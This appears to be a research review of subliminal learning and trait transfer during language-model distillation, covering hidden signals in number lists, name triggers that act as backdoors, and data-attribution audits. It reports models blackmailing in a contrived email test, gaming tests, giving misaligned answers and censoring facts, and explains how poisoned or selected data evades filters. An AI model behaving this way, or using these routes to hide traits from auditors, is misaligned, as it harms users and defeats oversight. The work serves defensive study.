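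The training method matters more than Cloud and colleagues' theorem suggests. The proof uses plain gradient descent, which is enough to pass on the trait in small image networks. In language models, Blank and colleagues found no transfer with plain gradient descent, because a few weights with very large gradients outweighed the weak pull towards the teacher's vector. They needed an optimiser such as Adam, which scales the step separately for each weight. They also found no transfer when they trained all the weights of three models, which agrees with Nief and colleagues' results on LoRA. Nief and colleagues add that, except at high ranks, most of the effect lies in the single strongest component of the weights that LoRA adds, roughly as expected if the student had learned one direction.

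### Noise in the weights

Hadley and Gultepe asked whether the link between owls and numbers comes from a learned association. For example, a model told to love cats could write more nines because people say cats have nine lives. They added random noise to the weights of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, then used the same noisy copy of each model as both teacher and student. Noise should blur a learned association and weaken the transfer, but the change in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama.

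Hadley and Gultepe conclude that, in passing on a trait, a teacher behaves almost like a random network. It turns each system prompt into a slight, arbitrary change in the numbers it produces, and only a student with the same arbitrary weights can link that change to the prompt. This is decent evidence, but it comes from one version of the test, and noise may have made the models easier to shift for some other reason. If Hadley and Gultepe are right, related traits need not leave similar traces in the data. Numbers from a teacher that loves tigers would look no more like those from a teacher that loves lions than like any others, so an auditor could not screen new data by comparing it with known bad datasets.

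Hadley and Gultepe's results conflict with those of Blank and colleagues on one point. Students learned a recognisable steering vector only if Hadley and Gultepe had used one to make the teacher. Students of teachers with a system prompt acquired the preference just as well without learning such a vector. When Hadley and Gultepe froze the student's weights and trained a vector alone on the same numbers, only data from steered teachers transmitted the preference.

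Part of this conflict may come from the measurements. Hadley and Gultepe compared their students with a vector extracted from requests such as "Tell me about cats". Blank and colleagues used the shift that the system prompt itself produced, which is closer to what the student had to imitate. Hadley and Gultepe's failure to train a vector on prompted data is harder to explain this way, although they tried only one layer per model. The models also differed, which seems to matter a great deal. In Hadley and Gultepe's experiments, Llama 3.1 students of prompted teachers named the target animal almost every time, while Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1. Building an audit on either account of what the student learns would be unwise.

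### Many weak examples

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, ignore the network's interior and consider only the probabilities it assigns. Let s be a system prompt, p a user's prompt and r a response. Their hypothesis is that two functions, φ and ψ, turn text into vectors such that

log Pr(r | p, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r).

The vectors need only about 10,000 entries, far fewer than the number of possible texts. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, 2026), a set of lecture slides on the work, cites earlier measurements showing this structure in a wide range of modern models.

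Each training example then has a score for a given trait, namely how much the system prompt s raises the log-probability of its response:

score = log Pr(r | p, s) − log Pr(r | p) ≈ (φ(s) − φ(∅)) · ψ(p, r)

Fine-tuning on examples with positive scores moves φ(∅), the model's state with no system prompt, towards φ(s), so the model begins to behave as if it had been given the prompt. A teacher's number sequences automatically have positive scores on average, because the teacher sampled them under the owl prompt, which makes them more likely with the prompt than without it.

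A made-up example shows how such data can get past a filter. Suppose scores for a trait have a standard deviation of 1, and average 0.05 for the teacher's examples and 0 for harmless ones. A filter set to flag 5% of harmless examples will flag about 5.5% of the teacher's, so it barely distinguishes the two. But over 10,000 of the teacher's examples, the scores add up to about 500, while the standard deviation of that sum is only about 100. The student learns from the combined effect of all these examples. An audit that averages scores over the whole dataset could also detect the signal, if the auditor has a suitable model and thinks to test for the trait.

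The same reasoning suggests that data can carry a trait even if no teacher wrote it. Aden-Ali and colleagues took an existing preference dataset, in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse response, and used OLMo2-7B to score every pair for a trait. They kept the top tenth, removed anything directly related to the trait, and trained students on what remained. When the trait involved an animal, some students mentioned that animal in unrelated answers. One, asked about budgeting, warned of "the elephant in the bushes". Other students replied in a foreign language after training only on English text, or gave tyrannical advice.

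These effects also appeared in students from other model families. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) found the same for flattery and misalignment. In every student model tested, the selected data increased the trait more than a random sample of the same dataset did. This is evidence against the idea that a different base model protects the student. Aden-Ali and colleagues expect such transfer because they think ψ is similar across models, but this leaves unclear why number sequences from an owl-loving model do not transfer as well. The most likely reason is that real sentences contain faint hints that affect most models in the same way, whereas numbers contain only the quirks of one model. The formal guarantee does not resolve this question, because it assumes that the scoring model and the student's starting model are nearly the same.

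An auditor who relies on provenance should also ask how the data was selected. Every example in Aden-Ali and colleagues' subsets came from a standard public dataset, and a record of who wrote each one would have looked normal. The effect came from the choice of which tenth of the data to keep.

### Random numbers without a teacher

Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used number sequences that did not come from a teacher model. They took about 20,000 prompts asking a model to continue a list and filled in the replies with a random number generator. They trained a student on all the replies and estimated how much training on each number would push that student towards naming a chosen animal. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the same text with some of the numbers masked, which means the numbers stayed in the text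 but the model was not trained to predict them.

Llama-3.2-1B originally named the elephant as its favourite animal 17% of the time. Masking the 27% of numbers that pushed most strongly against elephants raised this rate to 80%, and masking half raised it to 92%. Masking the 27% that pushed most strongly towards elephants reduced it to almost zero, while masking numbers at random left it at about 20%. The rate for cats rose from 2% to 54%, but the rate for polar bears barely changed.

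The influence was spread across many numbers. When Long and Paulo ranked all the numbers and masked one tenth of the ranking at a time, the elephant rate climbed steadily from 1% to 50%. This resembles Aden-Ali and colleagues' many weak examples more than a handful of divergence tokens. The numbers that worked best varied between models, even between versions of a model that differed only in random seed and data order, so no fixed list of dangerous numbers could capture them. An estimate based on the untrained model worked much worse than one based on the trained student, raising the elephant rate only to 25–28%.

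Long and Paulo call their work preliminary and are unsure why it works. The effect also took deliberate optimisation, and the failure of random masking suggests that such effects seldom arise by chance. But the work shows that a trait can come from data in which no person or model has hidden a message, since the same text produced both a model that loved elephants and its opposite.

### Clean data that brings out an effect

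Adding harmless data sometimes weakens the effect of suspect data. Schrodi and colleagues nearly eliminated subliminal transfer by taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher. But Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that harmless data can also strengthen the effect.

Researchers told a Qwen3-8B teacher to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for users who gave their name as Michael. A student trained on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. A new student trained on the combined lists answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. The name had become a trigger, a feature that must be present before the behaviour appears. More training on the Michael lists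 alone did not have this effect, and even twenty times as many Michael lists produced German in at most 4% of answers.

Three other experiments by Clarke and colleagues involved no subliminal learning, and the suspect content was visible in the examples. In the first, students learned obsolete bird names from an 1838 book, and some began to answer general questions like someone from the 19th century. The second used examples of gaming a test, with a system prompt that explicitly asked for this. Developers use such prompts in the hope that the model will behave badly only when asked to. In the third, Clarke and colleagues trained a small image network on digits from 0 to 4 that had a white patch in the corner and the false label 7, then tested it on other digits with the patch.

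| Suspect data | Behaviour tested, with the trigger present | Suspect data alone | Mixed with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers from a German-speaking teacher | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Obsolete bird names | Answers like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Gaming a test when told to | Gives misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Patched digits labelled 7 | Reads other patched digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

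The misaligned answers are the most worrying result but the smallest effect. The original model already gave such answers 4.3% of the time under the same system prompt.

Clarke and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple regression. In the suspect data, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael) always occur together, so either could account for the German teacher's influence. Training favours the smallest change that fits the data, and the task makes up much more of the input than the name, so the model links German to the task. Ordinary questions do not involve lists of numbers, so the model does not answer them in German. The clean lists contain the task without the German teacher's influence, which rules out the task and leaves the name as the explanation.

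In the formula they derive, the share of the trait that appears when an ordinary question contains the trigger is

1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of suspect and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean task resembles the suspect one. The constants a and c represent the model's reluctance to blame the task and the trigger, with a much smaller than c. With the values Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration (a = 50, c = 1,500), 5,000 suspect examples give 3% alone and 76% with 100,000 closely matched clean ones.

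The formula agrees with several of their other tests. Removing the names from the prompts eliminated the effect in all nine settings they tried. So did replacing the clean number lists with general instructions, which correspond to a q near 0. The formula also roughly explains Schrodi and colleagues' opposite result, if their biased data had no trigger to which the model could attach the trait. But it cannot explain why Gemma-3-4b learned the German trait from 50,000 or more suspect examples with no clean data, and it leaves out the optimiser, which again proved important. Subliminal learning is also not strictly confined to LoRA, since Gemma learned the trait when Clarke and colleagues trained all its weights, although the trait later faded in most of those runs.

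These experiments show that an auditor who trains a small model on a suspicious batch alone can find nothing wrong, even if the batch creates a backdoor when it is part of the full dataset. Some developers distil a student from several specialised teachers, which could produce a similar effect by accident. If one teacher has a bad trait, the subject it specialises in could act as the trigger, while the other teachers supply the clean data. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing templates and tags that identify the source before mixing the data, but they have not tested this.

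### Can anyone clear an example on its own?

These results suggest that whether an example is harmful depends on the example, the rest of the training data and the starting model together. If so, inspecting examples one at a time cannot establish that a dataset is safe. Three comparisons support this, each holding the text fixed while changing something else. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano changed a student with the same base model but did not affect Qwen2.5. Clarke and colleagues' 5,000 lists had no effect alone but a large effect when combined with other training data. Long and Paulo's random numbers made one model love elephants and another avoid them, depending only on which numbers counted in training. Someone who saw only the text would have to give the same verdict in both cases of each comparison, and would be wrong in one of them.

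The argument needs a fourth element, the training method, because the same data can pass on a trait when the model is trained with Adam but not with plain gradient descent, or at one LoRA rank but not another.

This claim is also weaker than it may sound, because some examples are harmful almost regardless of the data around them. Clarke and colleagues found that risky financial advice made a student misaligned on every kind of prompt, even without clean data in the training set. A reader can reject such an example without knowing anything about the student, but cannot establish by reading that the remaining examples are safe. Rejection can also be mistaken, since Tice and colleagues found that documents about badly behaved AI systems left a model less misaligned after post-training.

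A better objection is that an auditor with the student's base model can do more than read the text. They can score each example by its likely effect on that model, which takes the starting point into account. If Aden-Ali and colleagues are right that the effects add up, the scores would too, and inspecting examples one at a time would work. But Clarke and colleagues' clean lists are a counterexample. The original model wrote them, and training a model on its own outputs should hardly change it, so their scores would be close to zero. Yet adding them raised the German rate from 0% to 72%. Scoring examples against the model improves on reading them, but it can still miss effects that depend on how examples interact.

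Nobody knows how often such interactions occur outside the laboratory. The language models in these experiments were small, and the researchers built or selected the data to produce an effect. Even so, the argument already limits what anyone who sells or shares training data can certify. A supplier can certify that a dataset contains no visible instance of a behaviour, but a certificate that the dataset will not cause the behaviour would be valid only for a specified student base model, training method and set of other training data.

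## Inherited traits observed in Gemini and other released models

In most experiments so far, researchers gave the teacher its trait on purpose, by telling it to love owls or training it to delete files. Released models also have traits that nobody gave them on purpose, and some of these pass to students too. The main evidence comes from two informal studies published in 2026, one by Google DeepMind and one by Conmy. In both, deleting the examples most closely connected to a trait barely reduced it. Having a different model answer the same prompts reduced it far more.

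### What SFT contributes to Gemini

Google DeepMind compared production Gemini models with versions that had no training after SFT. Besides the usual tests, the researchers ran the models on 50,000 anonymised prompts from users of the free tier of Google's AI Studio, and judge models checked the reasoning and answers for a list of behaviours. The versions behaved much alike on these real requests, as they had on contrived ones, although the researchers expect that many of the judges' detections were false positives.

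The result surprised the team. For the two models tested, it shows that reinforcement learning and other late stages changed little. One reader of the post asked how much of the remaining influence comes from SFT and how much from pretraining, which the result leaves open. Another suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety may be weak, in which case the finding is mostly about one company's training.

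*A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) lists this study and the one on failed filters among projects that Google DeepMind pursues with the Gemini teams to change production models. If Gemini's traits come from SFT, filtering the SFT data is the obvious way to remove a bad one.

### Three traits and seven explanations

To find out why such filtering works so poorly, Google DeepMind picked three traits that Gemini 3 Flash shows after SFT alone and that some other models lack:

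- Negative emotion. The test is a version of the one in Conmy's distress experiment, in which a user keeps rejecting the model's answers.
- Date confusion. The model doubts that the year is really 2026. The test has 800 prompts asking for summaries of documents from 2026, and the score is the share of responses in which a judge finds such doubt.
- Blackmail. In a modified version of a test from Anthropic, the model handles a company's email and comes across evidence of an executive's affair, which it could use as leverage. The researchers call the scenario highly contrived, so the score says little about how often Gemini would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

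They considered seven reasons why a trait might survive filtering.

| Explanation | How the trait would survive |
|---|---|
| Mild examples | Faint versions of the trait escape the filter, and the model generalises from them to stronger ones |
| Subliminal learning | The teacher's text carries a hidden signal to a student with the same starting weights |
| A persona from pretraining | SFT teaches the model that it is Gemini, and it adopts habits that it linked with Gemini during pretraining |
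| A persona inferred from the SFT data | The model works out what kind of assistant would give all these answers, and that kind of assistant has the trait |
| A gap in the prompts | The SFT prompts do not settle how to act in the test situation, so the model falls back on its pretraining |
| Harmful prompts | Certain prompts bring out the trait, however well the teacher answers them |
| Fixed in pretraining | The trait appears whatever the SFT data contains |

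These explanations overlap, and some are hard to tell apart by experiment. For example, a model that generalises from mild examples would behave much like one that infers a persona from them.

### Exchanging parts of two training pipelines

The researchers' method, post-training diffing, needs a second training pipeline that produces a model without the traits, and they used Olmo 3's. The two pipelines differ in the base model, the SFT prompts and the SFT responses, so the researchers could swap one part at a time and see when a trait disappeared.

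The researchers took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data and fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on them four times, each time with a different set of responses. One set was the original Olmo responses, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the second set, and the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one of the other two.

Blackmail and date confusion persisted in the student trained on Gemini's responses but not in the one trained on the original Olmo responses. Both students had the same base model and prompts, so the responses must have caused the difference. If pretraining had fixed the traits, all four students should have shown them, and if the traits depended on Gemini's own SFT prompts, none should have. The result therefore largely rules out the last three explanations in the table for these two traits. The students of Kimi and GLM also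 roughly followed their teachers' scores, so the result does not depend on something odd about Olmo's data.

Students, however, showed less date confusion than their teachers but blackmailed more. The researchers read this as evidence that some teacher traits transfer on a given set of prompts while others do not.

Negative emotion followed a different pattern. It fell when the researchers replaced Gemini's SFT prompts with Olmo's, but the choice of teacher then made little difference. They suspect that Gemini's prompts have a gap or provoke frustrated responses that other prompts don't, but they did not investigate further. Pretraining also seems to matter, because the Olmo base model scored much lower than the Gemini base model after training on the same Olmo data. The teacher clearly did matter in Conmy's distress experiment, where Gemma's student scored higher than Llama's. The teacher's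 effect on a single trait may therefore vary with the student and the teachers compared.

Olmo 3 almost never noticed the opportunity to blackmail, so its clean record probably reflects limited ability. The Gemini student trained on Olmo's responses is a fairer comparison because it noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the other students, and it was the least likely to take the opportunity when it noticed.

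### Deleting examples and replacing them

The researchers next mixed the two sets of responses, at first randomly, to find out which of Gemini's responses mattered. Date confusion rose smoothly as the share of Gemini responses grew, while blackmail rose more unevenly and needed fewer of them. Replacing a random 5% of Gemini's responses should therefore change either trait very little.

They then guessed which subsets of prompts might matter more. For 540 of the 10,000 prompts, Gemini's or Olmo's response involved playing a role, and for 734, either response mentioned a date. For each subset, they trained students with Gemini's responses only on those prompts, with Olmo's responses only on those prompts, and with those prompts removed.

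Gemini's responses to the role-play prompts were enough to produce blackmail even when all the other responses came from Olmo's data. When the researchers replaced only those responses with Olmo's and kept the rest of Gemini's, blackmail disappeared. Swapping the responses to the date prompts had the same effects on date confusion. But deleting either subset from the Gemini data had almost no effect on the corresponding trait.

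After deletion, a student trains on the other 9,460 Gemini responses, which give it no guidance on role-play. It has to extrapolate from how Gemini behaves elsewhere, and apparently does so well. Replacement instead gives the student 540 demonstrations of a different way to behave. The researchers describe "adjacent behavior" leaking in after a deletion, but they do not know whether this happens through an inferred persona or milder versions of the trait.

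Deleting a suspect batch and retraining, a natural way for auditors to test whether the batch causes a problem, would have wrongly ruled out both the role-play and the date prompts here. Methods that score examples by the estimated effect of removing them could produce the same error, although auditors can also use these scores to choose which responses to replace.

Replacement requires a good guess about which responses to replace. Role-play is not an obvious cause of blackmail, and the team identified it partly by swapping the responses in one component of Olmo's data at a time. They also guessed that refusals and responses that mentioned possibly being in a simulation might matter. Neither affected date confusion more than a random subset of the same size would. Nearly all of the sets they tried affected blackmail, including a set of just 89 prompts from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset,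 on which at least one of the two responses was a refusal. Using Gemini's responses to those 89 prompts raised the rate of blackmail in a student otherwise trained on Olmo's responses.

That makes role-play unlikely to be the only source of the blackmail. If many parts of Gemini's data can produce it, the others should still do so after one is replaced. A likely reason they did not is that the new role-play answers taught the student something that outweighed the rest. Replacement may therefore work mostly by adding good examples rather than by removing bad ones.

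The team calls these results preliminary. They cover one pair of pipelines, the blackmail measurements were noisy, and judge models both scored the traits and sorted the prompts into subsets.

### The same test on open models

Conmy repeated the blackmail experiment without access to a large company's training pipeline. In Conmy's version of the scenario, the company's direction conflicts with the model's stated goal. The teacher was Gemma-4-31b-it, whose blackmail did not pass to a Qwen student. It answered 20,000 prompts, mixed in the same proportions as in the distress experiment. The student was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion weights and had already been chat-trained. A judge identified 844 of the prompts (4.2%) as related to role-play.

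| Nemotron's training | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| No distillation | 4.7% |
| All of Gemma's responses | 25.8% |
| Gemma's responses without the role-play prompts | 26.2% |
| Gemma's responses, but with Qwen3.5-9B answering the role-play prompts | 8.7% |

The 25.8% combines three training runs, which ranged from 21% to 31%, so the drop to 8.7% is well outside the variation between runs. The new answers removed most of the increase that distillation had caused, but the student still blackmailed about four times as often as Qwen3.5-9B, which does so in 2% of trials.

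Like Qwen, Llama-3.2-3B failed to pick up the trait. It resorted to blackmail in one of 30 trials. Conmy attributes this to the model's size, since nearly half of its responses degenerated into gibberish or stray formatting. In an earlier version of the test, it wrote up to 80 emails in the voices of various characters and never acted as itself. The judge recorded one case of blackmail in that version, but the model was writing as the executive, threatening his mistress.

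The Qwen failure is harder to explain. In one transcript, the student read the emails about the affair, labelled them personal and ignored them. Conmy found that both students used tools inconsistently and engaged with the situation, which counts against the explanation that Nemotron's chat training made it better at using tools and reasoning through the scenario. An auditor who tried this dataset only on Qwen would have judged it safe for Nemotron.

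Trying several students is affordable with small models. In Conmy's distress experiment, training each one cost about $30. Having Claude Sonnet 4 judge every response added to the cost, but a cheaper model could do the first pass.

Conmy could not study date confusion because no model questioned the date in any of its responses (704 from eight Gemma and Gemini 2.5 models, and 64 from Gemini 3 Flash). However, Google DeepMind found the trait in the version of Gemini 3 Flash trained only with SFT, so Conmy's test may have been too weak to detect it. The results for the other models are therefore not good evidence that they lack the trait.

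### Censorship with almost nothing to filter

The third trait Conmy studied was political censorship. The teacher was Qwen3.5-9B, which denied about 44% of the documented facts in a set of questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and the Uyghurs. The Qwen base model already shows much of this censorship, so Conmy used Llama-3.2-3B as the student. Before the experiment, Llama denied about 1% of the facts.

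A filter based on Claude Haiku 4.5 searched the 20,000 training examples for anything sensitive about China and flagged four. Conmy removed those four and trained Llama on the rest, and the student denied about 35% of the facts. There was almost nothing on the subject to remove, so a more accurate filter for that subject could not have helped much.

Conmy then added 660 prompts about China to the original 20,000. When Qwen answered them, the student's rate of false denials rose to 48%. When Gemma 3, a more honest model on these subjects, answered the same prompts, the rate fell to around 5%, even though the 20,000 responses from Qwen were still in the training data. This supports the idea that replacement works mainly because it adds good examples, and resembles Tice and colleagues' finding that adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced misalignment more than filtering did.

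DeepSeek's own distilled models are a counterexample, because they show almost none of R1's censorship. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 answers with censorship and tested them on six smaller models, which DeepSeek had distilled from R1 with about 800,000 samples. These models censored only 0.15% to 0.30% of the prompts, about 30 at most. Most of those prompts concerned Tiananmen, and the researchers think a few censored samples may have slipped into the training data.

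In the same study, the researchers deliberately put 30 censored answers about Taiwan into a set of 1,000 reasoning examples and trained a Qwen2.5 model on it. The model then censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its maths and science scores barely changed. With only ten such samples, the censorship rate was still 82%. This form of censorship is therefore easy to teach with visible examples, although training on a very large amount of R1's other output hardly transmitted it.

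The two results may differ because the studies counted different things. When R1 censors a topic, it usually skips its reasoning and gives a stock answer that praises China. *R1dacted* looked for such answers and for refusals, whereas Conmy counted the facts a model denied. Conmy's test might therefore catch a distilled model that reasoned at length and then denied a fact in its own words, while *R1dacted*'s might miss it. The studies also used different prompts and starting models, so it would be useful to run Conmy's test on the DeepSeek models.

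### A habit in plain sight

Some inherited traits are easy to find in the data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its GPT-5 models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins. The habit began with a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, this reward scored responses with creature words higher than responses to the same task without them. The personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so these mentions were almost 80 times as common per response as in its other responses.

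The habit of mentioning goblins then spread to responses without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI describes a loop in which a model does this more often, some of its outputs become SFT data, and training on them reinforces the habit. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality but mentioned such creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, and its SFT data contained many examples that mentioned them. OpenAI has not measured how much of the increase came from reusing outputs as training data and how much from the reward.

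A keyword search works well in this case once someone knows which words to look for. OpenAI's investigators found that mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. User complaints and a curious safety researcher prompted the search, months before anyone found the cause. OpenAI later removed the reward and filtered the data at the same time, so a decline in mentions of goblins would not show whether the filter had worked.

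### What could be carrying the traits

Subliminal learning in the strict sense is unlikely to explain the traits that Gemini and Conmy's students inherited, because it normally needs a shared base model. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights, although two models from one developer might still be unusually alike. Conmy's pairs are stronger evidence against this explanation, because Gemma and Nemotron come from different companies, as do Qwen and Llama.

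However, a signal that no reader would notice can sometimes cross between model families. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found that hidden transfer between different models was much weaker than transfer within one model, but not absent. *Imprinting* provides stronger evidence, although its researchers planted the trait. They had two versions of Qwen3-32B, a harm-avoiding teacher and a harm-accepting one, answer the same science and reasoning questions, then trained students from other base models on each teacher's correct answers. In a test of decisions that set a business goal against human safety, a Granite student of the harm-avoiding teacher chose the safe option 51.5% of the time, compared with 28.1% for a Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher.

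Excluding the divergence tokens, roughly 2% of positions, from training reduced the gap between the Granite students by 59% and the gap between two Qwen2.5 students by 29%. Excluding the same number of random positions did not reduce either gap by much. Many of the positions that mattered held ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". But the three Granite students barely differed when the teachers were versions of a Mistral model, so this kind of transfer is not reliable.

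*Imprinting* also found that the difference survived when another model rewrote the teachers' responses. Replacement succeeded in the other two studies, but there the second model answered each prompt afresh, whereas a rewrite starts from the original answer and can keep much of its content and reasoning. Developers who want to replace suspect responses should probably generate new ones from the prompt alone.

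The evidence for the persona explanations is mixed. If SFT only taught a student that it was Gemini, and the rest of its behaviour came from pretraining, the three Gemini traits should have responded to the experiments in the same way, but they did not. Conmy tested a similar idea by removing every Gemma response that contained words such as "Google" or "Gemma". The student stopped identifying itself as Gemma but showed just as much distress.

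A persona that the model infers from the data as a whole is harder to rule out. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser, Lee and colleagues studied seven behaviours that Olmo 3 shows after SFT, such as presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. They trained on about 25,000 examples, removed the 10% or 25% that seemed most responsible for a behaviour, and trained again. For most of the behaviours, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model use such wording less.

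Training on coding problems alone also brought out most of the behaviours, including a liberal lean. Rosser and colleagues suspect that the model had already picked up a set of assistant habits late in pretraining, and that almost any chat-style data brings out the whole set. Part of the effect may arise because the model seldom gave a usable answer before SFT, so learning to answer at all would raise its scores on many behaviours at once. The assistant habits could explain the blackmail in Gemini only if they differed from teacher to teacher, because other teachers' answers to the same prompts did not produce blackmail.

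Mild examples remain a good candidate explanation, and a better filter might catch them. Early follow-up work on the censorship experiment suggests that general political content may carry the trait. A filter for politics would catch that content, which a filter for China missed. Conmy also suggests selecting examples with probes, which might detect something that judges miss when they read the text. So far, stricter judging has not helped much with distress.

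Judges can find bad examples that are distinct enough. To check their methods, Rosser and colleagues mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations and told a judge to remove half of the data. The judge removed 5,837 of the risky examples. Training on the full mixture produced misaligned answers 18.7% of the time, while training on the filtered data produced none.

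Refusal was the only behaviour that could clearly be filtered out of Olmo's ordinary SFT data, and the only one that did not increase at all when the model trained only on code or only on reasoning problems. It returned when the examples that the judge and the probe had linked to refusal were added to the coding data. Before filtering, a developer could run the same check by training a small student on data unrelated to the trait. If the trait still appears, removing the examples that resemble it is unlikely to be enough.

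## Data audits that score examples by their effect on a model

When reading the data does not reveal what causes a trait, an auditor can use training data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributes to a chosen behaviour. The example need not mention the behaviour, so in principle the method can flag a list of numbers as easily as an example that contains a lie. So far it has worked best on traits that researchers planted, and much less well on the ordinary behaviours of the language model Olmo.

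### A score from two gradients

The auditor first has to express the behaviour as a number, B(θ), where θ stands for the model's weights. If the behaviour is a preference for owls, B(θ) could be the log-probability that the model answers "owl" when asked for its favourite animal. The gradient of B, written g_b, lists how fast B changes as each weight changes.

Now take one training example, z. A step of gradient descent on z changes the weights by ηg_z, where η is the step size and g_z is the direction that reduces the model's loss on z fastest (the loss gradient with its sign reversed). If the step is small, the change in B is roughly the change in each weight times B's sensitivity to that weight, added up over all the weights:

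B(θ + ηg_z) − B(θ) ≈ η (g_z · g_b)

The dot product g_z · g_b is the example's first-order influence score. Training on the example strengthens the behaviour if the score is positive and weakens it if the score is negative. To cover a whole training run, the auditor can add up the scores from several saved versions of the model.

Suppose a model has two weights, both starting at 0, and B = w₁ + 2w₂, so g_b = (1, 2). One training example is a recipe with g_z = (3, −1), and the other is a list of numbers with g_z = (−1, 2). The step size is 0.1.

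- Recipe: 3 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = 1, so B rises by 0.1.
- Numbers: (−1) × 1 + 2 × 2 = 3, so B rises by 0.3.

The recipe moves the weights further, but the numbers do three times as much for the behaviour.

Replacing an example can work better than deleting it, because the replacement can push against the behaviour. Training on both examples above raises B by 0.4, and deleting the numbers leaves a rise of 0.1. If another teacher answers the same prompt with numbers whose g_z is (1, −1), their score is −1, so using them instead brings the total change in B to zero. This may partly explain why Google DeepMind could remove traits from Gemini students by switching the teacher on a few hundred prompts, but not by dropping those prompts.

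The simple score doesn't account for how the rest of training would adjust if an example were missing. Influence functions correct for this with a second table, which describes the curvature of the loss as pairs of weights change together. This table is far too large to compute for a model with billions of weights, so auditors approximate it, often with a method called EK-FAC. *Concept Influence* (2026) criticises influence functions for the amount of computation they need and for usually measuring the behaviour on a single test example, which can give higher scores to training examples that share the test example's wording than to those that share its meaning.

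### Scoring examples for a named trait

*Concept Influence* also uses gradients, but it measures each example's effect on a concept instead of on one test answer. The concept is represented by a direction in the model's activations, such as one a probe has learned. An auditor can then look for the examples that push the model towards flattery in general, without choosing one flattering sentence to represent it.

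A cheaper method skips the gradients and checks where each example's activations lie along such a direction. If the direction represents a character trait, it is often called a persona vector. To find one, the auditor has a model write some responses that show the trait and some that do not, then looks for the direction that best separates their activations. Rosser and colleagues did something similar with a probe in their Olmo study, and scored each training example x as

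s(x) = ŵ · (h(x) − μ),

where h(x) is the average activation over the example, μ is the average over the whole training set, and ŵ is the probe's direction scaled to length 1.

This kind of audit can take place before training because it requires a name for the trait and a model that can process the text, but no trained student. Its weakness is that it measures only how closely an example resembles the trait in the model's internal representations. Training on a high-scoring example might not contribute to the trait, while a low-scoring one might do so by some other path.

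Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* uses activations to represent both a change in behaviour and each training example, and matches the two by the angle between them. Goodfire then checks the match by editing the dataset and retraining. In the version that Rosser and colleagues adapted, the auditor asks questions that bring out the behaviour and measures how the activations shifted between the starting model and the trained student. Examples whose activations shifted in the same direction get high scores. The method takes account of what training did to the model, but it requires a trained student.

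The log-probability score of Aden-Ali and colleagues, which measures how much a system prompt s raises the probability of a response, needs neither gradients nor activations. For preference data, with a preferred response r⁺ and a rejected one r⁻ to each prompt p, the score becomes a difference of differences:

w = [log Pr(r⁺ | p, s) − log Pr(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log Pr(r⁺ | p) − log Pr(r⁻ | p)]

For instance, a model might give the two responses log-probabilities of −41 and −43, a gap of 2. If a system prompt telling it to flatter users changes these to −40 and −44, the gap becomes 4 and the score is 2. Training on this pair should make the model slightly more like one that had been told to flatter.

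Aden-Ali and colleagues used the score to select subsets that carry a trait. This is easier than auditing an unfamiliar dataset because they chose the system prompt themselves. An auditor would have to run the score for each trait they were worried about, and could miss any others. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* offers a way to check such subsets. The researchers used the score to select preference data for flattery or misalignment, with every response cut to 20 tokens. They then applied SALVE, a method that searches for text describing what a dataset teaches, and it detected the traits in the selected data. They ran SALVE three times for each student model on the selected data and three times on a random sample as a control.

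Rosser and colleagues compared several scoring methods on their mixture of risky financial advice and harmless conversations, where they knew which examples contained the risky advice. For each method, they removed the highest-scoring half of the data and retrained the model on the rest.

| How they chose what to remove | Risky examples removed | Harmless examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
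|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 0% | 18.7% |
| At random | 50.3% | 49.7% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 29.2% | 12.2% |
| Activation matching | 67.6% | 32.4% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 23.6% | 2.7% |
| Judge model reading the text | 97.3% | 2.7% | 0.0% |

The judge did much better than the other methods, as expected when the bad examples are openly bad. More surprisingly, EK-FAC removed more of the risky examples than activation matching did but left twice as much misalignment. Activation matching may have found the risky examples that matter most, or the retrained models may have differed by chance. Either way, the share of bad examples a method flags only imperfectly predicts how much of the behaviour it will remove.

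### Looking for a trait that nobody has named

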